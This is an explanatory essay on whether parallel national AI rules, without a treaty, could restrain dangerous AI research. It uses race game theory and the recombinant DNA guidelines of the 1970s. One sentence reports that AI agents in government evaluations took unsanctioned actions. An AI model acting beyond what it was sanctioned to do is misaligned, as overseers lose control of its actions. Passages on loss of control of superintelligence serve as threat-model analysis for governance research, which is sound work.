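# Similar national rules without a treaty: can they coordinate AI research worldwide?

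## The idea of coordination through similar local rules

In parallel regulation, separate jurisdictions adopt similar rules under their own authority, without a treaty requiring them to. AI policy has largely developed this way. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counts 95 countries that had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. Fewer countries have passed laws. It is an open question whether separate national rules could restrain dangerous AI research everywhere it matters, or whether that would take a treaty.

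Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, suggested in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that separate local rules could coordinate AI research. The essay took issue with people who feared that AI might kill everyone yet dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Grace thought many of them pictured coordination as one grand agreement among all the world's powers, which every party would have reason to break. She tentatively proposed, in a passage of three sentences, that widespread concern about AI research might instead lead to "a wide crop of local regulation", which "need not be centrally organized across the world" to coordinate research, "as long as it grew up in different places similarly". *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom and Three Pathways*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Grace's essay seminal and reports that slowing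 AI has since become far more popular among people who worry about it.

The passage makes three claims, any of which could fail separately. First, concern about AI leads many places to regulate it, though it could just as well lead only to speeches. Second, the resulting rules are similar, which Grace attributed either to interests that governments share or to norms that spread between them. Third, similar rules are enough for coordination, meaning that the actors who matter behave compatibly, whatever the cause. This last claim could fail even if a hundred governments had nearly identical AI laws, because one well-equipped laboratory could continue its work in a country that never checks compliance.

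The shared interest Grace named is staying in power. She wrote that every rational government should worry about losing power to "automated power-seeking systems with unverifiable goals". Developers train modern AI models instead of writing them line by line, and nobody can reliably tell by inspecting a trained model what it will aim at. More money, access and influence help a system pursue almost any large aim, so it could become a rival to whoever governs now, whether a parliament or a single party. The argument is attractive because it does not require governments to trust one another or share any values.

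But that argument assumes that a government believes the danger is real and ranks it above other fears, such as falling behind a rival. The strategies governments have published so far suggest a different ranking. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies and found support for national AI research in 71 of them and ethical AI use in 68. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that many governments see a fair share of AI's benefits as the more pressing half of the problem. Strategies are promotional documents, so the count probably overstates the enthusiasm. Still, the shared interest that governments have written down most often is in having more AI research.

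### Coordination without agreement

Grace uses everyday examples to question the assumption that coordination requires a deal. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because each person would rather not and knows enough about sand to see why. Almost nobody walks down the street in Victorian dress either, but for a different reason. Grace thinks historic clothes are often nicer to look at than modern ones, and even people who strongly agree don't wear them, because it is "not done". She also mentions norms about acceptable speech, where people punish offenders partly for fear of what will happen to them if they don't. Such a norm can survive even when few people believe in the reasons for it.

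The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *Diagnosing Norms*, distinguishes independent from interdependent collective behaviour. People put up umbrellas when it rains whatever their neighbours do, but they follow fashions and social norms partly because of what others do. A government that restricts risky AI research because it fears losing control is acting independently, whereas one that is copying respectable countries may stop when they stop. Bicchieri allows that a custom, her word for independent actions that happen to be alike, can become a norm and a norm can become a custom, according to *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

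Norms can also either encourage or discourage the same activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes them as the unplanned result of people's interactions, so they could have turned out differently. A reader who reviewed *Let’s think* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, wrote that genetically engineering humans is embarrassing to work on in our world, but that one can imagine a world in which it is "cool" and "exciting". Training very large AI models currently brings more prestige than shame, but that could also have been different.

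A bigger problem with the sand comparison is that people who eat sand harm only themselves, so a few exceptions don't matter. Grace's comparison holds if building dangerous AI is bad for the builder and the builder knows it, and she concedes that this leaves irrational people and people with unusual values to deal with. With AI, those exceptions might be the whole problem, because one developer's mistake could reach everybody. There are few of them for now, which helps her case. As Schwab and colleagues note, the most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China, so restraint in other countries is welcome but has little effect on the outcome.

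### Where similar rules come from

Political scientists call the growing similarity of policies across countries "convergence". *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) lists several of its causes, four of which matter most for AI.

Governments may independently solve the same problem in similar ways. Holzinger and Knill use the umbrella image for this too, since everyone opens one when a rainstorm starts.

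In emulation, a government adopts a rule because respected peers have it, with no evidence that the rule works. It may treat the number of adopters as a sign of quality, want to look legitimate, or be in a hurry. Copying also takes little effort. Holzinger and Knill report that imitation is especially likely when an innovation is poorly understood and its consequences are unclear, which fairly describes AI. They distinguish emulation from lesson-drawing, in which officials study how a foreign rule has worked before borrowing it.

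A large market can also make countries' rules more alike. Firms may find it cheaper to follow that market's rules everywhere than to run two systems, and other governments may then adopt similar rules. This is called the Brussels effect, after the European Union's capital, or the California effect, an older name that comes from the state's car emission standards. Governments may also relax their rules to keep industry from leaving, which pushes standards down. Holzinger and Knill note that strict product rules can spread through trade because a country can refuse a foreign product that fails its standards. Rules about how firms make a product raise costs at home and are much harder to enforce at the border, and most scholars expect competition to weaken them. A limit on how a company trains an AI model looks more like a production rule than a product rule, so competition may weaken it too.

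The remaining source of similar rules is explicit agreement, where governments sign a treaty or belong to a body such as the EU and so have a legal duty to adopt the same rule. Grace argues that the world can do without it. She relies on shared problems and norms, and does not mention markets in the passage.

Research on environmental policy offers some evidence on which source matters most. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) studied 24 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence* (Gilardi 2012) reports their finding that policies grew more alike mainly through binding international harmonisation and communication between countries, not through competition for business. This is partly good news for Grace, because communication alone made policies more alike, but so did the legal obligations she hopes to do without.

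Nobody can tell from the texts of similar AI rules whether governments arrived at them independently or copied them. The statistician Francis Galton raised the general problem at an anthropology conference in 1889. He pointed out that if the customs of many societies all descend from a single model, someone who compares them has only one observation. Likewise, twenty similar AI laws could reflect twenty governments' separate judgements that the danger is real, or one government's judgement that nineteen others copied. The difference affects how long the laws would last, since a government that copied a rule has no reason of its own to keep it when it becomes expensive.

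Sometimes a law's text shows that it was copied. Gilardi retells a case from the political scientist J. C. Sharman in which Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that its law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on Mexico's list.

In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. They scored each pair by the share of its combined fields that appeared in both registers. Chile and Colombia were most alike, at 0.85, but high similarity was not limited to countries in the same region. Mexico's register and a repository of mostly European cases scored 0.83, the next highest. Pairs of registers that appeared within two years of each other averaged 0.540 and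 other pairs averaged 0.504, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Das and Guha conclude that similarity alone cannot establish borrowing. Establishing it requires evidence of contact, such as a shared template or an official who explains where a clause came from.

### Similar in wording, in duties, in conduct

Two countries' rules can be similar in their wording, in the duties they create, or in how they change what companies do, but only the last kind of similarity produces coordination.

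Suppose two countries pass identical laws requiring any company that plans to train a very powerful AI model to first assess the dangers and send the assessment to a national safety office. In one country, the office employs forty engineers, who visit data centres and have already stopped a project. In the other, the office has no budget for reading the assessments. A company with laboratories in both countries will soon notice that the second is the easier place to do its riskier work. Despite having the same law, that country has become a haven, a place that attracts an activity because it permits, or does not police, what others forbid.

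The actual pattern is close to this. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. They covered four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses, and reporting serious incidents. They write that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provision in force.

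Even a binding duty can have no effect in practice. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats mandates and budgets as what determines whether a government can carry out its commitments, and a statute may leave the details to rules that officials have yet to write. Companies may also follow guidance that isn't legally binding. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The researchers acknowledge that they would not have found this by reading legal texts. Anyone who counts statutes will therefore miss some coordination and infer a good deal that doesn't exist.

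### What a rule on AI research can apply to

Much safety law regulates products, and its duties begin when they go on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that AI laws also tend to be written on the assumption that a company first develops a system and then releases it, and that the danger comes from outside users. Such laws would apply too late for Grace's purposes, because the system she worries about would be dangerous to build and switch on, whether or not anyone sold it. There is already some evidence of harm before release. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action.

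A rule on research can apply at several points before a model is released. One is the training run, the long computation that produces the model. A government can ban or license runs above a certain size, or it can require a risk assessment before a run starts, an option that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions. Another is between training and release, when a law can require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities.

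Companies also use their own models internally, which is called internal deployment. They often run these models with fewer safeguards than customers get, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and use them to speed up AI research. The law on this is unsettled. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to such use. Kwon and Casper think it mostly does, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". A bill before the US Congress, by contrast, counts a system as deployed only when the company gives outsiders access, so the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover a model used only inside the company.

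Publication differs from the other cases because the aim is to keep knowledge from spreading. Grace suggests a journal could verify a result and record who found it first without printing the details. The physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

Whatever point a rule applies to, legislators have to specify which research it covers. They usually want to cover frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, and exempt the rest. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions of the frontier and finds none that everyone accepts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as performance no more than a year behind the best. This definition adjusts as the field advances, but a company cannot easily tell from it whether a planned run will count.

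So some legislators count training compute instead, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. South Korea chose 10^26 and added two conditions, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls into the EU's stricter class but outside Korea's. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind leading models doubles about every six months. At that pace, they cross a tenfold gap in about twenty months, so the mismatch matters less for the leading companies than for the companies trailing them.

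Compute is an increasingly rough proxy. Regulators rely on self-reported figures from companies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers now gain more than they used to from later stages of training and from letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer. But a number has one advantage for parallel regulation, because governments can match it without negotiating. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample that define general-purpose AI or some part of it, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, and it is hard to say what matching those definitions would mean.

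A centralised alternative would set such limits in one binding agreement and have an international body monitor and enforce them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals in this area. The four that name a figure would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

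## When similar rules are enough: the incentives between states

Similar rules won't restrain countries for long if each would gain by dropping its own. Many people think AI puts countries in that position. They argue that if the United States slows its research, China or a less careful company will take the lead, and perhaps take over the world. Grace responded in 2022 with some small two-player games, which show that an arms race is only one of the possible situations. Which one the players face depends on how likely advanced AI is to destroy them all.

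### Grace's game

Grace starts with an ordinary arms race between two states. Each chooses whether to build weapons, and loses 1 if it does. If only one builds, it takes 10 from the other, so the builder ends up with 9 and the other with −10. If both build, neither can take anything, and each ends up with −1. If neither builds, both stay at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by building whatever the other does (9 rather than 0, or −1 rather than −10), but both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

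AI differs because it might kill the builder too. Suppose that if anyone builds, everyone loses 10 with probability p, and otherwise the arms race payoffs apply. Grace worked through the case where p is 0.5; the general case follows. A lone builder gets 9 if the world survives and −11 if it doesn't (the 10 everyone loses, plus the cost of building), which averages 9(1 − p) − 11p, or 9 − 20p. When both build, each gets −1 or −11, which averages −1 − 10p. A state that refrains while its rival builds loses 10 for certain, either to the rival or to the disaster.

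| A state's own payoff | Its rival refrains | Its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It refrains | 0 | −10 |
| It builds | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If its rival refrains, a state does better by building only when 9 − 20p > 0, which means p must be below 0.45. If its rival builds, the state does better by building too when −1 − 10p > −10, which is true for any p below 0.9.

Below 0.45, a state builds regardless of what its rival does, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.45 and 0.9, a state prefers to build if its rival builds and to hold back if its rival holds back. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Above 0.9, neither state wants to build, even if its rival does.

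| p | Build alone | Both build | Refrain while the rival builds | What a state prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | −3 | −10 | To build |
| 0.5 | −1 | −6 | −10 | To match its rival |
| 0.7 | −5 | −8 | −10 | To match its rival |
| 0.95 | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | To refrain |

These numbers only illustrate the logic. Grace says she made the parameters up, and points out that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of researching powerful AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses similar tables, warns readers to trust only the order of the payoffs.

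The 0.9 threshold is the weakest part of the game. In this model, a second builder adds no danger once a rival has built. Building then costs a state 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if the world survives, so a state that refrains above 0.9 is only saving the cost of building. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that credits Grace with the idea, treats building as free, and its assurance game continues until doom is certain. If each of two builders instead brings a separate, independent chance p of disaster, the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.68, because joining a race now makes it more dangerous.

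### What parallel rules do at each level of risk

If both states have passed laws against building and p is 0.2, either one would gain 5 by repealing its law or quietly not enforcing it while the other kept enforcing its own. Parallel rules are unstable in this case, and only an outside penalty worth more than 5 would make them hold.

Similar national rules are most useful when p is between 0.45 and 0.9. At p = 0.5, neither state is tempted to build while its rival refrains, since building alone brings −1. But each fears being the only one to hold back, which brings −10, whereas joining the race brings −6. A domestic law can reassure the rival because foreigners can watch how it is applied. A government that refuses a licence to one of its own leading companies gives its rival better evidence of restraint than a speech would.

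Above 0.9, a government that understands the danger has no reason to build, whatever other countries' laws are. This is Grace's sand-eating case, where good information is enough. A government might still want a law for domestic companies that doubt the danger, or that would profit from building without bearing most of the loss.

### How much trust a state needs

No government will ever be certain that a rival is holding back. Let q be the probability it puts on that. If it refrains, it can expect −10(1 − q). If it builds, it can expect q(9 − 20p) + (1 − q)(−1 − 10p). The two are equal when

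q = 0.9/p − 1,

and a state with more confidence than this does better to refrain.

At p = 0.5 it needs to be 80% confident, at 0.6 it needs to be 50% confident, and at 0.7 about 29%. A government that is more afraid of the danger therefore needs less trust, so scientists who persuade both governments of the danger reduce the amount of trust that diplomats have to build.

The trust a government needs in each rival rises quickly with the number of rivals. If three other states must all refrain, and the government treats their decisions as independent, it needs about 93% confidence in each to have 80% confidence in all three (0.93 cubed is about 0.80). With ten rivals, it needs about 98% confidence in each. But the decisions may not be independent. Governments that respond to the same evidence will tend to hold back together or build together, and if three rivals were certain to act alike,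 80% confidence in the group would be enough.

The figure also has to account for enforcement. If a state is 95% sure that its rival intends to uphold its law and 85% sure that the rival can police its own companies, it is about 81% confident overall, which is barely enough at p = 0.5. A state would probably have much less confidence in the mostly non-binding provisions that Schwab and colleagues found.

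*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the fullest argument that AI is a problem of trust. It starts from the premises of those who favor racing, that superintelligence (an AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. But then a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of a system that can defeat a superpower's army would be as bad as losing to one. Whoever ran the system would also have that same power over their own country. On this view, p in Grace's game includes war and perhaps a coup, as well as runaway AI.

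Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could cooperate even if they were far from perfect at checking on each other, but this depends on the payoffs they chose. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least about 11% likely to do the same, which is much lower than Grace's 80%. Their general point is sound, since the required trust falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a race, but nobody has measured how much more valuable it is.

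They also give a counterexample. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. A state that cares about its own survival would then build, despite the risk to humanity. Evidence that lowered the 20% to below 10% would change its mind, and a credible Chinese law might be such evidence.

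### "A sliver of hope"

Grace says friends often tell her that even if racing will probably kill everyone, it is still worth it if there is "a sliver of hope" of surviving, the future would be somewhat better with one's own side in charge, and the other side will build AI anyway. They reason that the whole future is at stake in that small chance.

This reply is correct for the column of the table where the rival builds. Up to p = 0.9, a state whose rival builds loses less by building too. But the reply assumes that "they will build anyway", and parallel rules are meant to make that less likely.

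Grace suggests that even if its rival is racing, a side might do better to put its effort into safety, because its discoveries would also make the rival's AI safer. Her friends object that the rival may ignore the research, and may have worse values or lock in a foolish version of them. She doubts that foreign values are that much worse, since she thinks most humans with vast intelligence available to them would have a similar chance of a good future. She then builds a spreadsheet to work through the question.

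In it each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, meaning whatever makes its AI more powerful. In her example, the best choice is to spend everything on safety, even though the conditions seem to favor racing. Unaligned AI, which doesn't share its makers' aims, has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. The rival spends nothing on safety and is more likely than the player to waste a good outcome. A player who moves from no safety work to full safety work sees its chance of winning fall from 50% to zero. But half of that work carries over and brings the rival halfway to full safety, which outweighs the lost chance of winning.

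This result depends mostly on the carry-over. If none of the research reached the rival, a player who chose safety would lose to an opponent as reckless as before, and the friends would be right. Grace calls her models flawed and concludes that it is far from obvious whether a player in this position should speed up or slow down.

### Whether the risk is high enough

In the same essay, Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. That risk is well within the range where her game is a prisoner's dilemma. The case for an assurance game therefore has to depend on extinction being worse than winning is good. Her game gives both the same magnitude, 10, which favors racing.

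If the disaster means a loss of 100 instead, the prisoner's dilemma ends at p = 0.08. A state that put the risk at 10% would then need 80% confidence in its rival, as it did at 50% in the original game. The LessWrong post gives a general rule that, when building is free, the dilemma ends where p equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from doom. A 10% risk is enough to end the dilemma if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if doom is 99 times as bad. The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". His claim holds only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

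A bigger prize has the opposite effect. If winning is worth 20 and the disaster is still a loss of 10, building is the better choice against a restrained rival up to p = 0.63. One commenter on the post thought the prize could be as large as the loss, because the winner might get to shape the whole future and a leader who expects AI to cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry. The size of the loser's loss doesn't affect the value of p at which the dilemma ends, but it changes how much trust a state needs. At p = 0.5, if defeat meant a loss of 4 instead of 10, the required confidence would fall from 80% to 50%.

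*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the policy research institute RAND, reaches a similar dividing line. In its model, two countries race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace, or faster with less attention to risk. Racing improves a country's chance of arriving first but no longer guarantees it. If racing raises that chance from 50% to 80%, and arriving first is worth 10 more than arriving second, the expected gain from racing is 30% of 10, or 3. If the shared harm from haste is less than 3, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, they face a coordination problem, in which each still wants to speed up if it thinks the other will.

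Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fix the chance of catastrophe at 15% whenever the winner has raced, and vary the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give three outcomes much like Grace's. Both states race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they need to trust each other to pause, and above that, each pauses even without such trust. If the states are less sure that speeding up would bring victory, the two boundaries fall to roughly 0.8 and 2.2.

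On these figures, a government that really believed in a 15% risk of human extinction would have to value winning very highly to prefer an unrestrained race. However, the agreement between the models is weaker support than it looks. Nearly all of them start from a prize for the winner and a disaster for everyone, so it isn't surprising that they have a point where one outweighs the other.

### Governments that disagree about the danger

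Grace's players share one estimate of the risk, p, but real governments don't, and the least worried one may decide the outcome. If one state puts the risk at 0.3, it builds whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the risk at 0.6 would prefer mutual restraint, but it builds too because it can see that the first state won't hold back.

Even two worried governments can end up racing. At p = 0.7, each needs only 29% confidence in the other to refrain from building. But if each is 75% sure that the other doesn't take the danger seriously, its confidence is at most 25%, and both build. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for common knowledge of the risks, where each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Similar laws could help create this common knowledge, particularly if their preambles and risk assessments state what each government fears.

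*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why agreement may be hard to reach. Nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments may look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack a rival's programme but also less likely to restrain their own. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing. If they are right, the United States could bring about the race it fears.

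Sharing information about a hazard might make a race worse. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a laboratory finds a hazard and has to decide whether to announce it. Hazards of this kind are more likely when research is far along, so a competitor who hears the announcement also has reason to think the laboratory is further along than it seemed. The competitor learns that rushing is riskier, but also that it has less time to catch up. If the lost time matters more to it, it speeds up, though it might give up if the lead looked insurmountable. Good information could coordinate everyone, as Grace hopes, but this works best when the information is only about the danger.

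### Secret programmes and slow discovery

Ash's second argument doesn't depend on the size of p. A country attacked with nuclear weapons can fire back, but a country whose rival secretly finishes a well-aligned superintelligence has already lost and can't build its own in reply.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a version of this problem as a race between two firms, though they say the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm advances until it decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. If they find out slowly, stopping first becomes dangerous, and the firms can keep racing until disaster even though both would rather end the race.

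They then let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection does not always help. When trust is moderate, a modest improvement can lead each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops early. Only a larger improvement removes this problem. Governments with parallel rules could face the same problem if they can only partly see each other's compliance, because each would have reason to wait for the other's law to take effect first.

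A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading AI gets ahead of it. The possible outcomes again depend on the hazard. When it is low, firms can only race. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint is possible, and when it is high, restraint is possible but the all-out race is not. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but racing can remain possible even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can. Restraint is harder when firms hide their best models for a while before release, since a firm that cheats can build up a longer lead before anyone reacts. Laws that apply only at release do not prevent this.

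Secrecy also becomes more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing while everyone complies, so a country that starts cheating later in the pause can catch up faster. In one case, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So two countries with identical laws might trust each other in the first year of a pause but have good reason not to by the fifth.

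### Leaders, laggards and time

Grace's players are equals, but the temptation to cheat differs between a leader and a laggard. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation they call subversion, in which the leader is confident enough of winning to pause, and the laggard sees that pause as its one chance to overtake. There is a little experimental evidence that people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments may not behave like experimental subjects, but a law that the leading country finds easy to keep may be one that the country in second place has a strong incentive to break.

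The game also has only one round, whereas real states make the choice again every year. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help. If slower development earns decent profits in the meantime, and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given year, each side has something to lose by provoking the other into a permanent race. But the game ends when one side reaches AGI, so nobody can punish the winner afterwards. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, presents another RAND model, which starts from a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. Repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike make matters worse in this model, but cooperation could become possible once it includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

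Grace's game also leaves out impatience. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a separate part of the pressure to race, alongside the contest for the prize and the harm that racers impose on others. Governments have their own reasons to be impatient. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration faces an election every four years, so its short-term interest may conflict with what is best for the country over decades. A state could therefore be in an assurance game while its politicians are in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

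### An easy coordination problem?

In an April blog post, *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what stops the people in charge from agreeing to pause. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies and all say that AI poses a huge risk. Grace doubts that the four would fail to get a mutual pause if they all decided they wanted one. They would also need China's leader to agree, and she asks whether the obstacle there is that none of them has his phone number or that they have nothing he wants.

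The post is about a deal between a handful of people, not parallel rules, but the same arithmetic applies. At p = 0.5, each of the five would have to be about 95% confident in each of the other four. The list may also be too short, since it leaves out Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Rendall and colleagues quote in August 2026 calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

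In January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, Amodei publicly advocated slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support.

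These remarks suggest an assurance game but don't prove that the companies are in one, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race and would say so. The two games differ in what a player does once everyone else has stopped, and no AI company has yet faced that choice.

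## Recombinant DNA: from a scientists' moratorium to national guidelines

In the 1970s, close to thirty countries adopted similar rules for research using recombinant DNA, though no treaty required them to. Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. In her essay, Grace lists it among valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution.

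### The pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer gene among people, and he contacted Berg to object (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but he put the experiment on hold after talking to colleagues.

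Splicing became much easier in 1973, when the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a method that could join DNA from any two organisms. Berg then chaired a committee for the US National Academy of Sciences, which published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal in July 1974. The committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment (Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025). One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into carriers that could infect bacteria. The committee also asked for an international meeting and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research.

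Although nobody enforced the moratorium, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written to see what people worried about AI could learn, found that everyone observed it, including scientists who disagreed with it. They gave up little, because the committee had kept the list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and the pause lasted only seven months before the meeting. The moratorium still made some Europeans suspicious. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled a colleague complaining that the Americans had taken the first interesting results for themselves and were now keeping everyone else out.

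The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States. They mostly discussed how, rather than whether, to resume the research. One of them, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that his colleagues were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". The organisers doubted they would get any agreement. But on the last night, a law professor frightened the scientists by explaining who might be liable if someone got hurt. The next day, a large majority backed the organisers' recommendations, which matched each class of experiment to a level of precaution and ruled out a few experiments.

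### An American text and a British one

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4. They also used biological containment, which meant working with strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. Each institution needed a local committee to check that its scientists complied. The guidelines applied only to research with NIH money, though other federal agencies soon adopted them.

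Britain published its own code the same summer. It set stricter standards for laboratories but covered weakened organisms in less detail. A national committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, whose members included scientists, laboratory employees and members of the public, considered experiments one at a time. Government safety inspectors had legal powers to enter both university and company laboratories, so Britain never had the American problem of private research falling outside the rules.

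### Who copied whom

In January 1977 Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, told California's legislature that every country capable of the experiments had begun work on safety (*Testimony/California State Legislature*, 1977). She overstated the case only slightly. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, surveyed 32 countries and found that nearly all of them had their own guidelines or were using someone else's by July 1979. The exceptions included India and Iran, where an American government report had found some research under way in 1977 but nobody acknowledged using any guidelines.

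Most countries borrowed. The table groups those whose source Russell could identify, as things stood around 1980.

| Source of the rules | Countries |
|---|---|
| Mainly American | Brazil, Hungary, Israel, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Mainly British | Denmark |
| Parts of both | Australia, Belgium, East Germany, Taiwan |
| American and Soviet, in one case with West German parts | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia |
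| Own text, drawing on both | Canada (February 1977), France (December 1977), West Germany (February 1978), Japan, Soviet Union |

Some of this looks like emulation. Mexico adopted the American guidelines, and many of its scientists had trained in the United States. Japan came closer to lesson-drawing. It sent large delegations abroad to study other countries' controls, and eight ministries examined the question before it wrote its own rules. Galton's warning applies in either case, because nearly all of the thirty cases trace back to Berg's letter and the meeting at Asilomar, so they were not independent discoveries of a danger.

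Two European bodies without power to make rules, the European Molecular Biology Organisation (EMBO) and the European Science Foundation, also helped by comparing the American and British texts and advising governments. John Tooze, EMBO's secretary, sat on the committees of several international organisations and attended the NIH's drafting meetings. The Foundation recommended the British code for Europe in October 1976, while EMBO left the choice open. Both advised against mixing the American and British rules, and the Foundation worried that a country might pick the weaker part of each. Several countries mixed them anyway, though not always to loosen the rules. Australia took its laboratory standards from Britain, whose standards were stricter, and its biological containment from the United States, which had worked it out in more detail.

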